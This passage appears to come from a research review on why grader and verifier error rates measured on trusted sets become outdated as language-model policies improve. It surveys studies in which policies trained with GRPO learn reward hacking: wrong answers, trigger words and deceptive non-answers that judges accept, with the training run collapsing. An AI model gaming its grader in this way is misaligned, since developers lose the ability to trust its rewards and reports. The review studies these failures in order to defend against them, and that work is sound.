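| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
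| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

Tang and colleagues report that all nine graders did worse on the newest models' CNN/DM summaries than on the oldest models', by about 10 points on average. They point out that the old summaries contain obvious faults such as repetition. The graders' ranking also changed, with QAFactEval dropping from first on the oldest summaries to fifth on the newest.

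About 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries came from the oldest models, so a single score across all of them mostly measured how well graders caught mistakes that current summarizers no longer made.

On XSum, six of the eight graders that the team could compare did slightly better on the newest summaries than on the oldest. XSum summaries paraphrase more and contain more errors, and several graders scored close to chance even on the old ones, so their accuracy could not fall much. The size of the drop on CNN/DM is uncertain. QAFactEval's 61.6 comes from thresholds fitted separately to each dataset, some of which are small. With one threshold for all the newest CNN/DM summaries, it scored 67.8.

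Tang and colleagues suggested extending the benchmark to summaries by large language models such as ChatGPT. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether such models' explanations help a reader spot wrong answers in question answering. They compared seven models, from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Three small commercial models judged each answer twice, first without its explanation and then with it.

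The researchers sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the grader's first verdict was right, then averaged the accuracy of the second verdict across the groups. This average tended to be lowest for the most accurate models, and the difference came from those models' wrong answers. Sorting by the first verdict removes some of the effect of difficulty, but the models did not all fail on the same questions. The graders also could not reason before giving the second verdict, so a more careful grader might do better.

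Zhu and colleagues also followed single models through training, which is closer to a developer's situation. They looked at grade-school math problems where a wrong answer had at first fooled the graders. When Tulu 3.1 8B had just learned from example answers, its explanations led the graders to the right verdict in 72% of these cases. After the next stage, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer, this fell to 60%. The researchers suspect that this stage made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

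People may have the same problem. In a small test with 40 problems, 19 undergraduates judged 84% of answers correctly without the explanations and 81% with them. The difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but they clearly didn't help much.

### Right answers that graders reject

A better policy can also raise a grader's false-negative rate. The clearest case is the rule-based verifier, a program that uses handwritten rules to compare a final answer with an answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of these verifiers on questions from four math datasets. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly on 1,000 examples.

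When the programs accepted an answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But they rejected about 14% of the model's right answers on average, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a challenging dataset. Such programs may not treat 90° and 0.5π as equal in a geometry problem, or 3 hours and 180 minutes as the same length of time.

A widely used rule-based grader from Hugging Face accepted 92% of correct answers from two reasoning models, well below its rate for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complex questions whose answers the rules handle badly. If an expert-labeled set contains only a weak model's answers, it will include few correct answers of this complex kind, and the grader will look more accurate than it is.

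Language-model graders have a similar weakness on hard problems. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because its own faulty reasoning had led to 1/5. On hard problems, 39.1% of its false rejections involved this kind of mistake.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that graders in that experiment rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. At those rates, if 2% of a policy's right answers are to problems from the hardest quarter, those answers add about one percentage point to the grader's overall false-negative rate. If training raises that share to 20%, they add almost ten. On any given problem, the graders accepted right answers from strong models slightly more often than those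 from weak ones, so such an increase would come from the change in which problems the policy solves.

The survey also shows that different kinds of grader tend to make different kinds of mistakes. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

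False rejections can cluster by task as well. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. For each model, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. In a batch of 222 programs by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 rejected every solution, depending on the test condition. A trusted set with many outputs from only a few tasks could easily miss such programs or make them seem more common than they are.

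### Harder problems, wrong keys and fixed thresholds

The rise in false positives could have causes other than better-hidden mistakes, but harder problems aren't one of them, because Zhou and colleagues compared all the models on the same problems. They found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong answers caught by graders without extended reasoning, though the two thinking models did catch more mistakes on easier problems.

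Mistaken answer keys are a more serious possibility. If a problem's key is wrong, the experiment counts a correct solution as a failure and records a false positive when a grader accepts it. This would distort the results more for strong models, because they find the right answer more often and make fewer real mistakes. Restricting the experiment to problems that every model sometimes fails doesn't prevent this, because even an easy problem can pass that filter if its key is wrong.

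Graders reject correct answers often enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right, and an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right. Many of those cases involved formatting or notation. Zhou and colleagues tried to handle such cases by having other programs and two language models recheck rejected answers.

Even so, wrong labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's real mistakes and accepted all its right answers. The measured share of mistakes caught would fall to 17% only if three-quarters of the answers labeled wrong were actually right. With 38.5% of them right, the measured share would be about 42%.

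*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) confirmed on three programming benchmarks that a fixed set of tests accepts more wrong programs when a stronger model writes them. For graders that return scores, however, the rise may come from a fixed threshold, which is Iyengar's explanation. If a better policy's outputs all score higher, right and wrong alike, more of the wrong ones will pass the old threshold even though the grader still ranks right outputs above wrong ones as well as before. Raising the threshold then solves the problem.

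Finding the new threshold requires labeled outputs from the current policy, so an old trusted set would be stale even in this mild case. Changing the threshold also doesn't always work. Unit tests and graders that output only "correct" or "incorrect" have no threshold to raise. In AggreFact, Tang and colleagues fitted separate thresholds for old and new summarizers, but accuracy on CNN/DM still fell.

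### Stronger graders

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a stronger grader helped least with the strongest models, so outdated graders may not fully explain the missed mistakes. GPT-4o caught more of weak models' mistakes than Qwen2.5-7B did, but its lead shrank as the graded models improved. On reasoning problems in ordinary language, both graders caught fewer than half of the strongest model's mistakes, and Qwen2.5-7B caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

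Newer graders do better on proofs from 2025. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three sets of model-written olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false-positive rate averaged 13.3 points higher than the frontier models', while their false-negative rate differed by only about a point.

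The small models failed in ways similar to the primes example. Some repeated a proof's faulty step and approved it. Others filled in a missing argument themselves and then treated the proof as complete. Better instructions helped a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors with 12 specialized prompts, where an error counted as found if at least one prompt exposed it. A combination of prompts designed to also accept sound proofs raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three sets. These graders evidently had much of the necessary ability but did not use it without better instructions.

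Frontier graders had more trouble with more recent proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training label 888 model-written proofs of university-level results for *AdvancedMathBench*, then asked the leading models of July 2026 to judge them. The second column of the table gives each model's score for writing its own proofs for undergraduate problems, as marked by the team's automated grader.

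| Grader | Score as a prover | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 64.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 3.6% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 4.8% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 is a far better prover than gpt-oss-120b, but the two had almost the same error rates as graders. On a smaller set of matched problems, better provers did tend to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78 across 11 model configurations), but they also tended to reject more valid ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as an error.

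The table overstates how often these graders err in ordinary use, because the team kept proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts and dropped those that were easy to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro's balanced accuracy here is 71.5%, about 16 points below its best result in Naik and colleagues' tests. The selection and the more advanced mathematics may explain that gap just as well as any improvement in the models that wrote the proofs. Kong and colleagues don't report grader errors separately for each of those models, so their results don't show what result Zhou and colleagues' comparison would give with frontier models on both sides.

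The stronger and weaker provers tended to make different mistakes. When GPT-5.5 failed, the most common reason was a wrong approach or a misreading of the problem (41 of 94 failures), and only two failures came from incomplete arguments or muddled references. The weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed most often through faulty reasoning (81 of 177 failures), and 18 of its failures came from incomplete arguments or muddled references. As a grader, though, GPT-5.5 overlooked many faults that it seldom makes as a prover. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning and 25 had structural faults such as missing steps.

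A grader can also reach the correct verdict through poor judgment. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when it also had to locate the error and explain it properly. If a trusted set records only "right" or "wrong", a grader gets full credit for rejecting a proof for the wrong reason.

Training on expert labels for similar proofs helped a grader more than general ability did. The team trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs, and accepted a proof only if the model approved it in all eight grading attempts. On 94 proofs held back from training, this grader accepted 15% of invalid proofs and rejected about 21% of valid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 20% and rejected 37%. The test is small, but it suggests that a developer can close part of the gap with recent, relevant labels.

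Other evidence suggests that solving and grading are partly separate skills. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked the steps of their own math solutions more accurately than they had written them, which suggests that a grader can be weaker than the model it grades. But *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that on real students' solutions, judge models, including GPT-5.2, were much further from the correct marks than human graders were. Their most common fault was misjudging how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Students' mistakes are not especially sophisticated, so graders can also have trouble with errors that are merely unfamiliar.

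If no single grader is good enough, a developer might combine several, which works best when they make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Claude was lenient on coding and strict on research, while GPT-5.4 was the reverse, so error rates measured on one kind of task may not hold for another.

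Graders' mistakes overlap more in math. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote can then make matters worse, because a wrong answer that most graders accept will almost always pass. Iyengar found that voting lowered the best achievable precision on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

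*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains why an average error rate hides this problem. Suppose a grader accepts half of a policy's wrong outputs. If every wrong output has an even chance of passing each check, three independent checks let only one in eight through. But if half of the wrong outputs always pass and the other half never do, three checks still let half through. The paper argues that stronger policies produce more of the mistakes that always pass, and that a developer can measure how common these are only by using the policy's own wrong outputs.

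## Training against a fixed grader finds mistakes the set never sampled

In the comparisons so far, the models had mostly improved without being trained against the grader, and its weaknesses had no influence on which mistakes remained. But in reinforcement learning, the grader's verdicts are the reward. Each update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so training raises the share of mistakes the grader accepts. A frozen grader rewards the same mistakes for the whole run.

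Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, shows how training can reinforce a grader's mistakes. The policy writes several outputs for one prompt and the grader scores them. Each output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If the grader accepts one output in a group of eight, that output's advantage is 2.6 and the other seven get −0.4 each, whether the accepted output is right or wrong. So if the policy can't solve a problem and the grader accepts a single wrong output, the update strongly reinforces that output.

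### How a rare strategy takes over

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this kind of training to natural selection. They sort a policy's outputs into recurring strategies and describe the competition between them with the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. Let p be the share of outputs that use a strategy, f the strategy's average reward and m the average reward of all outputs. Then

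dp/dt = k · p(f − m),

where k is the speed of learning. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, and one that earns less dies out.

If g is the average reward of all the other outputs, then f − m = (1 − p)(f − g), and the equation becomes dp/dt = k · p(1 − p)(f − g). The log-odds of the strategy, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at a rate of dp/dt divided by p(1 − p). This leaves

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(f − g).

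The log-odds grow in proportion to the strategy's reward advantage. While that advantage stays the same, the odds grow by the same factor at every step.

Suppose a policy uses some strategy in 1 of 1,000 outputs, and the result is always a wrong output that the grader accepts. A trusted set of 300 random outputs contains no example of it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 0.74. Half of the policy's other outputs are right, and the grader accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The strategy then earns an average reward of 1, while the other outputs earn 0.525. If training doubles the strategy's odds every 20 steps and changes nothing else about the policy, the run goes as follows:

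| Training step | Share of outputs using the strategy | Outputs the grader accepts | Outputs that are right | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 53% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 3% | 54% | 48% | 15% |
| 200 | 51% | 77% | 25% | 70% |
| 300 | 97% | 99% | 1% | 99% |

At step 0, the trusted set correctly puts the grader's false-positive rate at about 10%. If the set included one example of the strategy that training later finds to exploit the grader, the measured rate would rise by only about half a point. The first 100 steps look harmless. The pass rate then climbs as it would in a successful run, while the old items still give a false-positive rate of 10%.

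During training, the grader also scores far more outputs than experts could label. In Qu and colleagues' batches of 1,024 proofs, a strategy used in 1 of every 1,000 proofs would appear about once per batch. Over 100 batches, a strategy used in 1 of every 100,000 has a 64% chance of appearing at least once. A set of 300 items would miss that rarer strategy 99.7% of the time.

Real training is less regular than this model. In the equation Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO itself, the growth in log-odds has an extra factor of p(1 − p), because the policy learns about a strategy only by sampling it. With the same reward advantage, a strategy at 0.1% gains log-odds about 250 times more slowly than one at 50%, so it stays rare for longer and rises more suddenly. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a strategy that earns reward on one problem may spread to others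 at once.

A strategy with no share can't grow in this model, since training only amplifies what the policy already produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same for traits that the reward ignores. In its simulated policy, a trait that no output showed couldn't become more or less common, but one that tended to occur in highly rewarded outputs spread. A habit can therefore spread without affecting the grader, because it tends to accompany something the grader accepts.

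### Which mistakes a policy can learn to trigger

The model predicts trouble only if some recognizable kind of wrong output is rewarded more than the alternatives. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's errors *random* if they depend only on whether the output is right, and *systematic* if they also depend on the question or on something in the output, such as its format.

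If the grader's errors are random, every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance, so no way of being wrong is accepted more often than another. The false-positive rate stays constant however the policy changes, so a rate measured on an old trusted set remains valid. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then keeps improving as long as Youden's J is above zero. A lower J slows learning but in theory doesn't change the end result.

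Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a particularly mild form of random error on Python problems. They chose groups of outputs at random and reversed every test result in them. With a fifth of the groups reversed, the policy's average reward on validation problems was within one percentage point of a run without errors, though given the uncertainty the loss could be almost three points. Reversing a group reverses all of its advantages, so at this rate 60% of the learning signal remains on average (80% − 20%). The researchers also redrew the errors each time a prompt came up, so the policy had no lasting weakness to exploit.

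Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors of a known kind to a verifier that made no mistakes on decimal arithmetic, then trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B against it. Because they knew the right answers, they could compute the true false-positive rate at every step. When the verifier also accepted answers that were slightly off, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned full reward, so the policy had nothing more to learn from and its accuracy leveled off.

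In other runs, the verifier accepted any output containing a certain word. The effect depended on the word, because the policy learned a style of answering along with it. With one word, the policy's working was mostly correct, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. With another, the policy invented results in its answers, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome of training. Training could collapse even when the false-positive rate started very low. In one comparison, a verifier with lopsided errors around the true answer caused a collapse, while a version with symmetric errors and a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

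Gupta and Joshi also conclude in their survey that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage tracked the reward advantage of the triggering outputs multiplied by how often the policy produced them at the start of training. The policy did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time the trigger was present, because the reward advantage was too small.

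Even an exploitable error may not affect every run. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which five of ten training runs against the same judge collapsed. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

Other errors depend on the problem, and the policy can't trigger them by changing how it answers. If an answer key is wrong, the verifier rewards one particular wrong answer to that problem, which doesn't help the policy on other problems. Gupta and Joshi report that answer keys built from a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. In one experiment, incomplete test suites for Python problems raised the reward without affecting held-out accuracy, and wrong solutions did not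 pass more often over 800 steps.

False negatives usually do less harm than false positives, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers in one common format, the policy stopped using that format, and its final accuracy was close to that of a normal run. Training therefore tends to lower the false-negative rate, as the policy learns which correct answers the grader rejects, and raise the false-positive rate, as it learns which wrong answers the grader accepts. The policy cannot avoid false negatives on a problem if the grader rejects every correct answer the policy can give.

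An average false-positive rate doesn't show whether a grader's mistakes are random or consistent, which matters in training just as it does in repeated checks by the same grader. Training slows down if the grader accepts a random tenth of wrong outputs, but it may fail if the grader always accepts the same tenth.

### Small policies against frozen judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured how much a judge's false-positive rate changes when a policy is trained against that judge. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that Wang had first trained briefly on worked solutions. Their task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. On 200 held-out problems, the smaller policy started at 33% accuracy and the larger at 61%.

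Each judge was an ordinary chat model that received the problem and the solution, but not the answer key, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes", adjusted on samples from the starting policies. For each pairing of judge and policy, Wang also used 2,048 of the starting policy's answers to set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones. That is far more answers than most trusted sets contain, and they came from the same policy that was about to be trained. Wang then froze the judge and its threshold and ran GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 outputs per step. GSM8K has an answer key, so Wang could measure the judge's true error rates throughout.

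The results for the 0.5B policy were:

| Judge | AUC at the start | False-positive rate at the start | False-positive rate in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16.1% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26.5% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28.2% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 26.8% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45.0% | 91% | 11% |
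| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43.0% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 44.9% | 99% | 9% |

With the 3B Qwen judge, the false-positive rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100% by about step 26, when the judge had scored fewer than 1,700 outputs. With the 7B Qwen judge, only one of four runs reached that point, at step 119. A judge that is much larger than the policy isn't necessarily safer. The 3B judge has 6.3 times as many parameters as its 0.5B policy, and the 7B judge has 4.9 times as many as its 1.5B policy, but the false-positive rate reached the halfway point much sooner with the 3B judge.

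Across the 12 pairings of judge and policy, average held-out accuracy never rose by more than four points, a gain that could be due to chance. But the judges accepted a growing share of the answers to the same held-out problems. For the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge, that share rose from 57% to 91%.

Accuracy on the training outputs could also have misled a developer. The 0.5B policy's accuracy there rose from about 22% to as much as 47%, but in the runs Wang examined, most of the rise came from the policy sampling its most likely answer more often. Those answers had not become detectably more accurate.

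Flat accuracy could also mean that the training recipe was too weak to teach anything. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and evaluated the policies on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved under them. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The judges do appear to have caused the steep declines, since the 0.5B policy ended at 32% with the answer key but at 2% under the weakest OLMo judge.

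The policy might instead have learned to solve the easy problems, leaving only wrong answers that were hard to judge from the start. To test this, Wang looked at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every initial sample. The judges came to accept about as many wrong answers on these problems as they did overall, so the policy's answers to the same problems had changed.

Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. Wang sorted 220 of them by their first error and found 127 with a wrong plan, such as a missing step, 54 with an arithmetic slip and 28 with a misread quantity. In one problem, the 1.5B policy had to count the pictures that three people drew. It correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Stronger models make similar plausible mistakes, but here training produced them without making the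 policy better at math.

The initial measurements still had some predictive value. Judges with a higher initial AUC had a smaller rise in false-positive rate, relative to the maximum possible rise (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also degraded less. A trusted set can therefore still help a developer choose between judges after its error rates are no longer accurate for any of them.

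However, the ranking is rough. Three judges in the table started with false-positive rates within two points of each other and ended between 76% and 89%. With the 1.5B policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same initial AUC, but the Qwen judge's false-positive rate rose faster and further. The interval for the correlation is also too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

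The models in this study were small. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the judges at most 8 billion. The judges answered in one word, without reasoning first, and a larger judge that reasons before answering might accept fewer wrong answers. Wang ran two to four training runs per pairing on a single task and used no KL penalty, a common reward term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The program that read the final answers also made some mistakes. In a check of 300 answers that it had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, 5.7% were right, which is too few to explain the rise.

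### More accurate verifiers, different outcomes

Huang and colleagues, who found that rule-based verifiers reject many right answers, also trained policies against several verifiers, using GRPO on a math dataset and starting from Qwen2.5-7B. To reduce wrong rejections, they had a language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected, comparing it with the answer key. When an untuned 1.5B model did the rechecking, the policy's best average over six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone.

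They then fine-tuned the same 1.5B model on labeled examples of right and wrong answers, which made it a better verifier by the usual test. On a fixed test set, it recognized more of the right answers, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right.

The fine-tuned verifier did worse in training. To check the reward, the researchers periodically had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. At about iteration 450, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's scores, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce outputs with no meaningful answer, which the verifier accepted. The policy's best average before the collapse was 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone. The reward from the untuned model stayed close to GPT-4o's scores throughout the run.

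The fixed test set contained real attempts by reasoning models, so it had no outputs like these. To test this weakness, the team wrote 13 kinds of deceptive non-answers to 471 problems and counted how often each verifier accepted them. The table gives the range of acceptance rates across the six kinds in their main results. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers the verifier accepts. Both cover only answers the rules had rejected.

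| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Deceptive non-answers accepted | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 5% to 26% | Stayed close to GPT-4o's scores |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 11% to 35% | Separated from them after about 450 iterations |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0% to 1% | Stayed close to them |

Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model more accurate on ordinary answers but also easier to exploit. Higher accuracy doesn't always make a verifier easier to exploit, though. xVerify-3B had the best scores on the fixed set and also resisted exploitation. It is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The other two write out their reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues think a deceptive output can steer that reasoning.

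The untuned model also accepted some kinds of non-answers up to a quarter of the time. The researchers suspect their policy was too weak to discover these errors during training. If they are right, a verifier that worked in one training run may still fail with a stronger policy.

Plesner and colleagues also trained with language models as verifiers, this time on Python problems. The verifier read a program and predicted whether it would pass each unit test. They also ran the tests to track the verifier's accuracy on the policy's own outputs. Qwen3 8B reached a validation score of 87.1% when trained with a 30B verifier and 90.0% when trained with the real tests. With a 4B verifier, the score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the reward from the verifier kept rising.

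Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the right outputs from the policies they were training, but the 4B verifier had lower precision. Precision depends partly on what share of the policy's outputs are right, so the 4B verifier may not have accepted a larger share of wrong outputs. A verifier that accepts 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% if four-fifths of the outputs are right and 83% if only half are. A policy that gets worse for any reason will lower its verifier's precision, even if the verifier's error rates don't change.

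Each verifier also graded a different policy, so part of the gap in precision may come from differences in the outputs rather than in the verifiers. Plesner and colleagues point out that separating these effects would require both verifiers to grade the same outputs. They trained only one policy with each verifier. The 4B result is consistent with exploitation but doesn't prove it.

### A calibration that held

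A frozen grader doesn't always get worse during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on competition math problems. Without seeing the answer key, their judge, based on a 27B model, estimated the probability that an answer was right. They calibrated these probabilities by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labeled answers from four models other than the one being trained, then froze the parameters.

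Across all 25,600 outputs from the run, the judge's probabilities differed from the share of answers that were right, according to the answer key, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap was 14.1 points for the same 27B model read in the ordinary way, from its next-word probabilities. The judge's average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge on a large scale, the reward would have risen above the accuracy.

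The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as with the answer key as the reward (76.9%). Random rewards produced 72.8%. The policies trained with the judge and with the answer key both began to write longer answers, averaging about 1,050 tokens instead of 837. Since this happened with the answer key too, the added length was probably not a way of exploiting the judge.

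The run lasted only 100 steps, whereas the exploitation in Huang and colleagues' experiment appeared after about 450. Each reward had only one run, and the two researchers work for the company that built the judge. An average over all outputs could also miss a rare exploit, because a strategy used in 1% of outputs can move the average reward by at most one point.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, but size alone can't explain the result. Wang's study had about the same ratio, with a 7B Qwen judge and a 0.5B policy, yet the judge's false-positive rate nearly tripled within 150 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.956 on the policy's outputs, and their recipe included a small KL penalty. Their special way of reading out probabilities may not have been decisive, because the same model's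 ordinary readout also showed no sign of exploitation. It gave too little reward throughout and never too much.

The calibration did fail when the problems changed. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run, so the policy was not learning to exploit it. They attribute the overconfidence to calibrating on labeled answers of mixed difficulty, and suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems.

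## How many labels are needed when most answers are right

The judge's false-positive rate is measured only on wrong answers, so measuring it takes more labels as the policy improves. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's second experiment, only 17% of the policy's answers were right, so a hundred labeled answers would include about 83 wrong ones. If the policy were right 98% of the time, a hundred would include about two.

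### Counting only the wrong outputs

Suppose the grader accepts a share F of the policy's wrong outputs, and experts find n wrong outputs in a random sample. The measured rate has a standard error of √(F(1 − F)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Setting that distance equal to the desired margin d and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² · F(1 − F) / d².

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 5 points, the number of wrong outputs needed, n, is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. To find them, experts must label right outputs too. If a share e of the policy's outputs is wrong, they need to label about n/e outputs, unless the developer can sample wrong outputs more often than right ones.

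| Share of outputs that are wrong | Labels needed if the false-positive rate is near 10% | Labels needed if it is near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 277 | 768 |
| 10% | 1,383 | 3,842 |
| 2% | 6,915 | 19,208 |

Both columns assume a margin of 5 points. The numbers in the second are larger because F(1 − F) is largest when F is 50%. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 10% takes far fewer labels, because the grader would accept about 15 of 30 wrong outputs at the first rate and about 3 at the second. But when only 2% of outputs are wrong, finding 30 wrong ones takes about 1,500 labels.

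Measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels. If accuracy is near 90%, about 138 labels of any kind are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. But a developer who stops at 138 labels will have only about 14 wrong outputs if the policy is right 90% of the time, and about three if it is right 98% of the time.

Medical researchers do the same arithmetic for rare diseases, because they can measure how often a test misses a disease only in people who have it. They use Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* presents as a chart. The formula divides the number of patients with the disease that a study needs by the disease's prevalence to get the total sample size. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* applies it to a test with 90% sensitivity, a 5-point margin and 10% prevalence,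 and also gets 1,383.

That study's protocol used an average prevalence for all the infections on the panel, which did not guarantee enough cases of the rarer ones, so the researchers planned to add archived and artificial samples. A developer who wants separate false-positive rates for math, coding and safety has the same problem, because each domain needs its own 138 wrong outputs. Planting errors to reach that number is risky, since the graders tested for *RewardBench 2* spotted planted errors more easily than natural ones.

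The figure of 138 is also slightly low. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* recommends 158 cases for the same precision when evaluating tests for an enzyme deficiency. That number matches the formula above with a standard correction for small samples.

How precisely a developer needs to know the false-positive rate depends on its use. For a corrected pass rate, Lee and colleagues derive a variance that, once the grader has scored a very large number of outputs, reduces to

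[(1 − R)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + R² · FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / (1 − FPR − FNR)²,

where R is the true share of right outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right items in the labeled set. When R is close to 1, the factor (1 − R)² makes the first term tiny. Take 300 labeled outputs from a policy that is right 98% of the time, and a grader with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%. The six wrong items add a standard error of only 0.3 points to the corrected pass rate, while the 294 right ones add 1.5 points.

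Six wrong outputs are therefore enough to check a grader that measures a pass rate, but more are needed if the grader supplies the reward in training, because training can make the wrong outputs it accepts more common.

### When the grader makes no mistakes on the set

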